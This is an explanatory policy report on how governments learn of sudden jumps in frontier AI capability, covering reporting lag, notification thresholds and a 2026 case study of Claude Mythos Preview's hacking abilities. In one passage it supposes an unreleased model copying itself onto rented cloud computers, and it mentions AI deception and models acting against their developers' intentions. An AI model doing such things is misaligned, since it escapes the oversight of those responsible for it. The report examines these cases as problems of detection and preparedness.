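# How Governments Would Learn of a Sudden Jump in Frontier AI Capability

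## What a capability jump is and when a government could first know of one

Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and only a few companies build them. Weeks or months can pass between when a new model first works and when the public can use it. During that time, nearly all knowledge of the model stays inside the company. Governments have several ways to find out sooner. Some laws require companies to notify officials of large training runs or dangerous incidents, and government laboratories test some models before release. Officials also get information from company briefings, employees, journalists and their own intelligence services.

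How much these channels matter depends on how quickly AI is changing. If models improve at a steady rate, an official who hears about a new one a month late loses little. The difficult case is a capability jump, which is a rise in what the best AI models can do that is well above the previous trend and happens within weeks or a few months.

### Jumps, fast progress and surprises

Distinguishing a jump from ordinary progress requires a trend line. A single test provides a poor one because models soon reach full marks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. They assume that a model's expected score on a test is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model is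 therefore expected to score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. On this scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, or a little under 0.05 units a month. The yearly gain is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A model half a unit above all earlier models, one month after the last record, would be a jump, while the same gain over a year would be ordinary progress.

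A change of pace is harder to detect. In the real data, Ho and colleagues found that the frontier gained 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. This faster progress was spread over many months and several companies. To test how soon their method would detect such a change, they simulated a doubling of the pace. The method usually caught it two to three months after it began, but on average it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed. A six-week jump would be over before the method detected it. The method also depends on test scores, which only the developer may have for an unreleased model. It is therefore better suited to determining afterwards whether a jump took place than to giving early warning.

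Public surprise is also a poor guide to when a jump has happened. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models in December 2024 and January 2025 and, as The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* recounts, shocked the world. DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had already released, on several benchmarks, and that its models had cost far less to develop than American ones. The surprise was mostly about who had built such a model and how cheaply, since anyone who had followed o1 already knew that a machine could do these things. The public can also miss a jump for a while because few people outside the company know of it, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Economic statistics would reflect a jump later still. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes how fast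 capabilities improve from how fast they change the economy, and the two speeds differ when rapid gains happen inside laboratories.

### How a frontier model comes about, and who can see it

A developer starts work on a frontier model by planning it, then orders chips and secures a building and electricity, or rents all of these from a cloud company. Suppliers and utilities see the orders, and outsiders can see some of the rest. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that gas turbines and connections to a nearby power plant are visible in satellite data. He also argues that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training a frontier model, though that inference becomes less safe once companies need computing on that scale to serve their customers. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, most of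 the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to track. From a data centre, a government can estimate how much computing a company could use, but it can learn very little about what the resulting model will be able to do.

The next stage, pre-training, exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The developer holds the records of the run, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can see some of those records. Many notification rules apply at this stage because they use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty begins. Belfield writes that a company could tell its government the start and end dates of a run beforehand,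 along with the expected computation, the data and the expected level of capability. Officials could check these figures against one another, since capability tends to grow fairly regularly with computation and data, and a mismatch would give them a reason to ask questions. Before governments asked for such information, he writes, they first heard of a powerful new model from the company's blog post.

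Post-training then turns the raw model into a useful one. Staff train it further on selected material, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, and test it between rounds until they are satisfied with the results. This stage needs less computation than pre-training but much more labour. It produces internal test scores and impressions among the staff, hardly any of which reach people outside the developer. Large gains can begin at this stage. Every model that Ho and colleagues found pushing the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in explicit steps, and developers teach this skill largely through post-training. An official watching construction sites and electricity bills would have had little chance of noticing these gains.

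Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems before, or without, release to outsiders. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that the system is already doing useful work, unlike a tool still under construction. An internal model generates none of the user reports, press coverage, academic analysis and scrutiny from competitors that a released one does. It may also be more dangerous than the released version, since staff often work with variants that comply with any request, and a company can let the model change its code or launch new training runs. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside companies, and think a growing number will probably stay there for their whole working life. Kwon and Casper contrast internal deployment with nuclear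 power, where US government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where the regulator receives trial protocols before testing starts.

Some developers let outsiders test a model before release, and then the trace is a set of results in someone else's hands. Four government bodies matter most:

- CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice; its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the current name and describes unclassified evaluations and voluntary agreements with developers.
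- AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, tests frontier models for the British government.
- The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, sets the classified threshold of cyber capability that makes a model a "covered frontier model" under Executive Order 14409.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

Once a model is released, anyone can use it, including officials with an ordinary account. Companies continue to develop it by giving it new tools, training it further and letting it compute for longer on each task, all without repeating pre-training. Users also find abilities that nobody had looked for. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who do not know how many eggs there are. Evidence from this last stage is scattered among customers, researchers and,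 where the developer has published the model's files, anyone who downloaded them.

### Three things to find out

A government would need to learn that a jump has happened, what the model can do, and who has it. The evidence for each comes from different places.

A rise in general test scores may be enough to establish the jump, but finding out whether the model can break into a power company's network or help design a pathogen requires specific tests. A success on such a test proves that the model has the capability, while a failure is only weak evidence that it lacks it. CFG gives the example of a hundred tests for lying. One lie is strong evidence that the model can lie, but a hundred honest answers show only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. Results that show no dangerous capability depend on the tests as well as the model, so a government that receives them needs to know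 how hard the testers tried to find one.

An official who knows exactly what a model can do may still not know who has it, because a trained model is a set of files that a foreign intelligence service could steal. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copies may therefore be somewhere other than where the model was trained. He also thinks it may be infeasible to verify to another state that a company has deleted every copy. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) consider an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers that agency would need.

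### Reporting lag and warning time

Reporting lag is the time between a capability's first existence and the moment a responsible official knows of it. It is the sum of four delays:

reporting lag = noticing + deciding + delivery + understanding

*Noticing* is the time until the developer realises what its model can do. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system in the United States, notes that new capabilities can emerge unexpectedly and go undetected for some time. The length of this delay depends largely on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's capabilities.

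*Deciding* lasts from that discovery until the company decides to tell a government. A company may wait because release dates and costs are commercially sensitive, or because it cannot tell which capabilities count as dangerous and fears that the legal protections for reporting won't cover its report.

*Delivery* is the time the report takes to reach an office that can handle it. The sender may not know which office that is. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses scenarios to examine the US government's readiness. In one, worried employees want to alert the government but do not know whom to contact.

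*Understanding* covers what happens inside the office, from the arrival of the report until a decision-maker knows what it means. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) say a receiving office needs technical competence, resources and the legal authority to act, and they expect governments to need significant time and talent to build these. Money is one constraint. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which also reported that CAISI had no permanent leader in November 2026. Divided responsibility is another constraint. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found that no part of government was clearly responsible for newer risks such as deception by AI systems.

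Warning time runs from when a responsible official learns of a capability to when that capability reaches outsiders or causes harm. Reporting lag and warning time together cover the whole period from when the capability first exists to that point, so for a given release date, each day cut from the lag adds a day of warning.

Suppose a company finishes post-training a model on 1 March 2027, and the model can now find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Company testers notice on 9 March. Managers and lawyers argue about it and decide on 19 March to inform the government. The report reaches the right office on 22 March, and the office spends two weeks checking it before briefing a minister on 5 April. The four delays are 8, 10, 3 and 14 days, so the reporting lag is 35 days. If the company releases the model on 26 April, the warning time is 21 days.

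If thieves instead copy the model on 25 March, the minister learns of the capability 11 days after outsiders get it, so the warning time is minus 11 days. The report had already been in a government office for three days when the theft took place. Even if the company's managers had decided in one day instead of ten, the minister would have learned of the capability on 27 March, two days after the theft.

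A positive warning time can also be too short to use. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. Mengesha and colleagues rated whether governments could deploy various emergency measures quickly enough in different AI crises. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could not do so without earlier preparation. The pilot was small, covering 13 of 65 measures with at most two ratings each, but it fits the common-sense view that three weeks' warning helps a government with a plan far more than one without.

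### The channels

Wasil and colleagues named several ways to detect a sudden acceleration in AI: interviews with developers' staff, government testing, formal company reports, whistleblowers and open sources. The table adds incident reports, intelligence and what anyone can learn after release. Its entries on state law follow Kwon and Casper.

| Channel | Stages it can see | Compulsory for the developer? |
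|---|---|---|
| Notification of training runs | Planning and pre-training | In the EU, above a compute threshold; the US federal duty ended in 2025 |
| Government testing | Post-training up to release, if the developer gives access | Voluntary in the US and the UK |
| Summaries of internal use | Internal deployment, once a quarter | In California, with New York to follow |
| Incident reports | Any stage, after something has gone wrong | In the EU and California, with New York to follow |
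| Company briefings | Whichever stage the company chooses | No |
| Employees and the press | Mainly post-training and internal deployment | No; California protects some whistleblowers |
| Intelligence and open sources | Chip purchases, construction and release; less often the stages between | No |
| Public use and benchmarks | Release and later improvement | No |

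## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: who knew what, and when

In the spring of 2026, news of one model reached governments through most of these channels. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had trained Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software with little human help. The company has published exact dates for several of its own steps. Most of the public dates for what officials knew come from press reports and show only the latest they could have learned it.

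### From training to announcement

The earliest date comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published alongside the model. During training, staff saw signs that the model would have very strong general capabilities. They worried that it might damage the company's own systems, so for the first time they held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before giving employees wide access. The model passed, and an early version went into internal use on 24 February. Some form of the capability therefore existed by then, so a reporting lag counted from that date may understate the true lag.

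Anthropic then spent several weeks using the model to look for security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, reported thousands of flaws that the software's developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering.

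The public first heard of the model by accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that a draft of the announcement was in an open data store among nearly 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic's publishing software made uploads public unless someone changed a setting. In the draft, the company called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". A spokesperson confirmed that the model existed, called it a step change and said that early-access customers were already trying it. Some outsiders therefore had the model no later than 30 days after internal use began.

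Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. It gave access to twelve launch partners, including itself, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and said it had no plans for a general release. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, did not require this restriction. The card's conclusions under that policy cover chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and automated research, but not hacking, the capability that most alarmed governments.

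### When officials knew

No public source dates the first briefing of US officials. The earliest dated report of one appears to be Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published on 29 March, which said Anthropic was privately warning top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune (2026) wrote on 10 April that the warnings had begun at least a month before, which would mean about 10 March or earlier. But Fortune credited this to Axios, whose article was only twelve days old and gave no starting date. The Hill's *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026) suggests a later date, because it says the White House stepped up its response within days of hearing about the model. It seems safe to say that some senior officials knew by 29 March, 33 days into internal use.

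According to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had briefed senior officials "prior to any external release". Early-access customers had the model by 26 March, and on 7 April Anthropic wrote that many partners had been using it for several weeks. If "external release" includes this early access, officials knew by about mid-March, but if it means only the April launch, a few private companies may have had the model before the White House heard of it.

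The date of a telephone call between the administration and technology executives is also unclear. *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had questioned executives a week before the launch. *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) describes a call in April with much the same executives, and adds that an earlier White House briefing had helped to alarm Vance. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* puts the call in the same week as a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos through an outside vendor, which suggests a date after the launch. There may have been two calls. If there was only one and CNBC dated it correctly, the White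 House briefing took place in March.

On these dates, the White House's reporting lag was at most 33 days from the start of internal use, and perhaps nearer two weeks. The warning time depends on which outsiders one counts. Claude Fable 5, the first model of this class open to the general public, came out on 9 June (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Government and Anthropic*, 2026), 72 days after the Axios article. For the unauthorised users, the warning time was a few weeks at most, and for the early-access customers it may have been negative.

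It is even harder to say when government testers received the model, because no handover date is public. Anthropic writes in the system card that it gave the model to outside groups, "including government organizations", and used their results in its risk assessment. At least one government body therefore had it before 7 April. AISI was probably one of them, because an unnamed tester's findings in the card closely resemble those AISI later published. Both include the first complete solution of a simulated attack on a corporate network and a failure on a second simulation built around industrial equipment. The match is imperfect, since the estimate in the card is that the first attack would take an expert over 10 hours, while AISI estimates 20.

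CAISI had a 2024 agreement with Anthropic, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes, so a route for testing already existed. But when the model launched, Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic had offered to help the government evaluate it and that nobody outside could tell whether officials had accepted. A week later, Rajan (2026), in *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*, relayed a Politico report that CAISI was actively testing the model's hacking skills, which Reuters could not immediately confirm. This first public sign of US government testing came 49 days after internal use began.

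### Who had a briefing and who had the model

Relations between Anthropic and Washington were unusually bad at the time. On 27 February, three days after internal use of the model began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. After a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Defense Department moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to stop military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued on 9 March. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal judge temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the two designations on 26 March, the same day as the leak. Officials were under orders to give up Anthropic's products for most of the month in which they had most to learn from the company. The order did not bar them from talking to Anthropic, and at least some briefings went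 ahead.

Public bodies differed greatly in what they had by the end of April. In the table below, the entries on American agencies draw on Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 21 April, as well as Platformer and Rajan. The European Commission entry draws on CP24's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026), and the California entry on Cal OES's state bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026).

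| Body | Earliest sign that it knew | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency | Briefed before 7 April | None on 21 April |
| CAISI | Briefed before 7 April | Reportedly testing by 14 April |
| US Treasury | Meeting with bank heads, 7 April | Still negotiating on 21 April |
| NSA | Reported as a user, 21 April | In use by 21 April |
| AISI | Probably testing before 7 April | Results public by 17 April |
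| European Commission | In talks with Anthropic by 17 April | Unclear |
| California's emergency services office | Bulletin, 28 April | Relied on statements by Anthropic and a security vendor |

The NSA was using a product whose maker had been labelled a risk by the NSA's parent, the Defense Department. CISA, which helps protect everything from banks to power plants, had received only a briefing. It had also lost more than a third of its staff, but Axios could not establish whether that had slowed the agency's efforts to get access. In Congress, staff on at least three committees had received or requested briefings by 14 April, according to the Politico report.

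Officials can learn from a briefing what a company believes about its model, but they need access to check whether the company is right. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, one administration official accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win friends in government, but also thought the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model. Without an evaluation, an agency had little way to tell whether a warning was sincere, exaggerated or both. On 10 June, well after the launch, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that agency technology leaders still lacked clear direction on how to get and use the model.

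Financial authorities reacted fastest in public. Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large American banks in the week of the launch. OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks* relays that the bankers were already in Washington for a board meeting when the invitation went out on Tuesday, 7 April. According to heise online, Bloomberg found that several of the banks had access to Mythos and that the government had asked them to use it to search for flaws. The Treasury was therefore urging banks to use a tool that it was still trying to obtain two weeks later.

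The published participant lists for Vance's call include Bessent but not Powell, so the central bank may have learned of the model after the Treasury did, possibly from the announcement itself. A supervisor who relied on the announcement would have had to work out what it meant for banks. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* notes that none of Anthropic's examples related specifically to financial institutions.

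Authorities outside the United States had less direct access to information about the model. Anthropic's accounts of its early briefings mention only American officials. The US government also helped to limit access to the model. Ramkumar and colleagues reported in May that the administration had asked Anthropic to hold off on giving more organisations access. An earlier Wall Street Journal report had attributed the government's opposition to a lack of computing power, which Anthropic denied in a statement to Axios, reported in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Access widened only on 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 initial partners. A British bank outside the first group would have spent the eight weeks until then hearing warnings about a model that it could not use to test its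 own systems.

### A jump or a fast trend

The best independent evidence of what the model could do is the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One of the institute's two kinds of test was "capture the flag", in which the tester hides a piece of text in a vulnerable system and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at them, averaged over five runs, using up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

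The other test measured whether a model could link many such skills together. AISI built a simulated corporate network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and estimated that the attack would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The test shows that the model can complete the attack but not how reliably, because three successes in only ten attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

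AISI had also made the task easier than a real attack. Its testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. No defenders were watching, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside them. The scores are a lower bound on the model's ability, though, because performance was still rising at the token limit. The model failed the simulation with industrial equipment, but this result is hard to interpret because it got stuck in the office-computing part and never properly reached the machinery.

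How large the advance looks depends on which of AISI's figures one uses. The average number of steps completed rose by six, a little under a fifth of the network, while complete takeovers went from none to three in ten. Counting only complete takeovers can hide steady progress until a model reaches the last step, so an official who heard only about the first one would have pictured a bigger leap than an official who saw the step counts. AISI's wording is consistent with both readings. It called the model a step up in a field already improving rapidly, with "continued improvement" on the capture-the-flag tasks and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks.

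Anthropic looked for a break in the trend of general capability. In the system card, it adapted the scale devised by Ho and colleagues, using about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. It then drew two straight lines through the scores of its own best models over time, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after it, and compared their slopes:

slope ratio = slope after the breakpoint ÷ slope before it

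A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. All three indicate faster progress, but the spread is wide, and few existing tests are hard enough to place the new model precisely. Also, when the breakpoint is the model just before Mythos Preview, the second line rests on a single gain, which could be either one large step or part of a lasting acceleration. Anthropic writes that it does not know whether the faster pace will continue.

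Knowing what caused the gain helps in judging whether another will follow. If AI systems had produced it by speeding up research, each new model could bring the next one sooner. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the advances it could identify came from human research, done without much help from the models of the time. It keeps the details secret, though it shared more of them with outside reviewers. Employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which the company estimated would less than double the overall pace of progress.

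People who thought Mythos continued an existing trend had good evidence within weeks. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told a conference in April that Mythos was ahead of the curve but not a "special model" (Fortune, 2026). By early May OpenAI had previewed a model with similar hacking abilities, according to a company spokeswoman cited by Ramkumar and colleagues. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that in about six months, models anyone can download would match the leading ones at finding bugs. By contrast, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* presented the model's arrival as the moment when AI began to discover unknown flaws in large numbers.

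Opus 4.6 had come out only in February, so the advance took about two months at most. In hacking, this was probably a capability jump: AISI measured a large gain on the hardest of its tests that any model could finish, and Anthropic's search for real flaws also suggests one. The case for a jump in general capability is weaker because the error bars are wide. In either case, Anthropic was clearly ahead for only a month or so. Ordinary progress would also have caused some of the alarm in Washington. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the administration's AI action plan, told The Hill that officials were realising that AI had not levelled off, although some of them had predicted the summer before that it would.

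### What depended on Anthropic's choices

Company briefings reached senior officials before the launch and led to meetings between the government, AI companies and banks. None of the published accounts attributes the briefings to a legal duty. Clark explained the company's reasoning in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026): "Our position is the government has to know about this stuff". Another developer could have taken a different position. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune he was most struck by how much everyone relied on the judgement of a few private actors who do not answer to the public.

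The leak was the only early sign of the model that Anthropic did not choose to give. It gave any government that followed the news twelve days' notice of the launch, but the leaked draft contained only the company's own view of its model, with no independent test behind it. The leak happened because of a wrong setting in a publishing system. Based on the public record, if Anthropic had stored its drafts properly and told nobody, there would have been no sign of the model before the launch, and Anthropic also chose the launch date.

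Government testing produced the most useful evidence, but it too required the developer's consent. In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework, so testing in the United States still depended on that consent. In Britain, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in September that Anthropic would give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to the model AISI had tested in the spring, only after its release.

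## Notification of large training runs

As far as the public record shows, officials in Washington first heard of Claude Mythos Preview after Anthropic had built it. Requiring developers to notify the government of large training runs could alert officials before a model exists. Such a requirement normally applies above a compute threshold, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part). The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and a US federal notification requirement that ended in 2025 applied above 10^26 FLOP.

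### Why governments count computation

A government worried about dangerous capabilities would ideally set its rules by capability. But Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what a model can do only after its training or even its release. Computation is a substitute that a developer knows in advance. Before a run starts, it has to choose the size of the model and the amount of data, because it must reserve enough chips. Those two numbers give a good estimate of the total:

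C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) used for each token. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two operations multiply the parameter by a value and add the result to a running total. About four more then calculate how the parameter contributed to the model's error.

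DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the former American one. An official who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

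Outsiders with the right records can also check a reported total of training compute. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training. Dividing the total number of operations by that time gives 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, a believable rate for the hardware it used. If the company had reported a tenth of those chip-hours for the same total, each chip would have had to exceed its maximum speed, and an inspector would have known that one of the figures was wrong.

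Capability has also risen with training computation, at least over long periods. Belfield notes that GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. Since only a handful of companies could afford such runs, a high notification threshold exempts everyone else. His proposals assume that more computation will continue to drive progress, and he writes that large algorithmic improvements would make them much less compelling.

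### How much time a notice buys

The length of a run is its total computation divided by the number of chips and the speed of each. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, each doing an effective 4 × 10^14 operations per second:

10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

A notice on the first day would reach the government 29 days before pre-training ended, and post-training would add more time before the model was finished. A law requiring notice 30 days before the start would extend the 29 days to 59, and one requiring a report only on completion would eliminate them.

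Notification of a training run can shorten the delays that follow a developer's decision to report a dangerous capability, because the company and the government office already have each other's contact details and testers can be ready when the model is. In the earlier example of a 35-day reporting lag, delivering and understanding the report took 17 days. Notification does not shorten the time the developer takes to notice the capability or decide to report it, because it comes before there is any capability to report.

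The 29-day run on 100,000 chips would take under three days on a million, so a rule that allowed two weeks for filing could produce notices of runs that had already ended. A million chips is no longer an unrealistic number. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's AI computing power had reached the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, roughly the kind of chip assumed here, by May 2026. The 100,000-chip run would have used half a percent of that. Companies with more chips have tended to train bigger models rather than finish sooner, but a law shouldn't depend on that continuing.

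### Frontier models under the threshold

A compute threshold gives warning of a capability jump only if the model responsible was trained with more compute than the threshold, which may not be the case. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He also wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years.

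According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said much the same on X and added that many of the models had used far less. The total apparently covers every stage of training, so a regulator could not put these models over the threshold by counting stages that had been left out. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification on X that the total includes reinforcement learning. Earlier, Willison (2025) relayed a statement from Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, although future models would be much bigger.

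"Most" leaves room for exceptions, which may be the most important models. Another LessWrong user replied to backslashN that the statement could be true even if Anthropic's largest models, the Mythos and Fable lines, used more than 10^26. He tentatively put Fable 5 at three times that amount, an estimate officials cannot check without access to Anthropic's records. If he is right, a notification threshold of 10^26 would have covered the models that most alarmed governments in 2026 but missed several others at or near the frontier, and if he is wrong, it might have missed them all.

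### How fast efficiency erodes a fixed threshold

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as a fall in the training computation needed for the same level of capability, through better algorithms or data. Ho and colleagues put the gain at roughly sixfold a year. If a capability needs C₀ FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of g every year, then after t years it needs

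C(t) = C₀ ÷ g^t

and the time for the requirement to fall tenfold is ln 10 ÷ ln g. With g = 6, this is 1.29 years, or about 15 months. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would therefore take 10^25 in March 2028. By the end of 2028 it would take 2.8 × 10^24, less than DeepSeek-V3.

Barnett cites estimates of g ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) suggests about 4.5 once gains from reinforcement learning are included. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found a much lower rate in the previous decade for programs that recognise objects in photographs. The computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving about every 16 months. The table applies each rate to a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

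| Yearly efficiency gain | Time to halve | Time to fall to 10^25 | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019) | 16 months | 53 months | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 (low end cited by Barnett) | 8 months | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 4.5 (*What's going on with AI progress and trends*) | 6 months | 18 months | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 5 months | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
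| 60 (high end cited by Barnett) | 2 months | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Even at the lowest of the recent rates, a fixed threshold loses most of its usefulness in two years, which is about as long as a legislature might take to pass a law and bring it into force.

The erosion may be slower for small developers. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer trying to copy last year's frontier model on a modest cluster would then gain less than the table implies.

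Efficiency gains also do not by themselves hide a jump at the frontier. A leading company can use them to train the same model with less computation or a better one with the same computation, and in the second case its run stays above the threshold. The gains certainly let later developers reach an old level of capability without notifying anyone. Kaplan's statement is more troubling because it shows a leading company advancing the frontier with runs below the threshold.

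### Gains that the formula leaves out

The formula 6ND covers one pass through a set of training data. Developers now get much of a model's ability in other ways.

Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that rewards good outputs. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A developer can apply this training to a model that it pre-trained a year earlier. If the law covers only new pre-training runs, the developer would not have to notify the government. A law that counts all the training a model has ever received would require a new notice only if the additional training pushed the total over the threshold. Progress since 2024 has also been faster on METR's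 time horizon, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the time horizon's growth accelerated by 40% in October 2024, roughly when developers were turning to reinforcement learning.

Distillation is the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. If a model that uses 400 billion parameters per token writes a trillion tokens of worked solutions, generating them takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on that text takes another 1.8 × 10^23. The total is about a tenth of the European threshold, yet the smaller model may gain much of the larger one's skill. Distillation usually spreads a capability rather than creating one, so a government that misses it is more likely to be wrong about who has the capability than about whether it exists.

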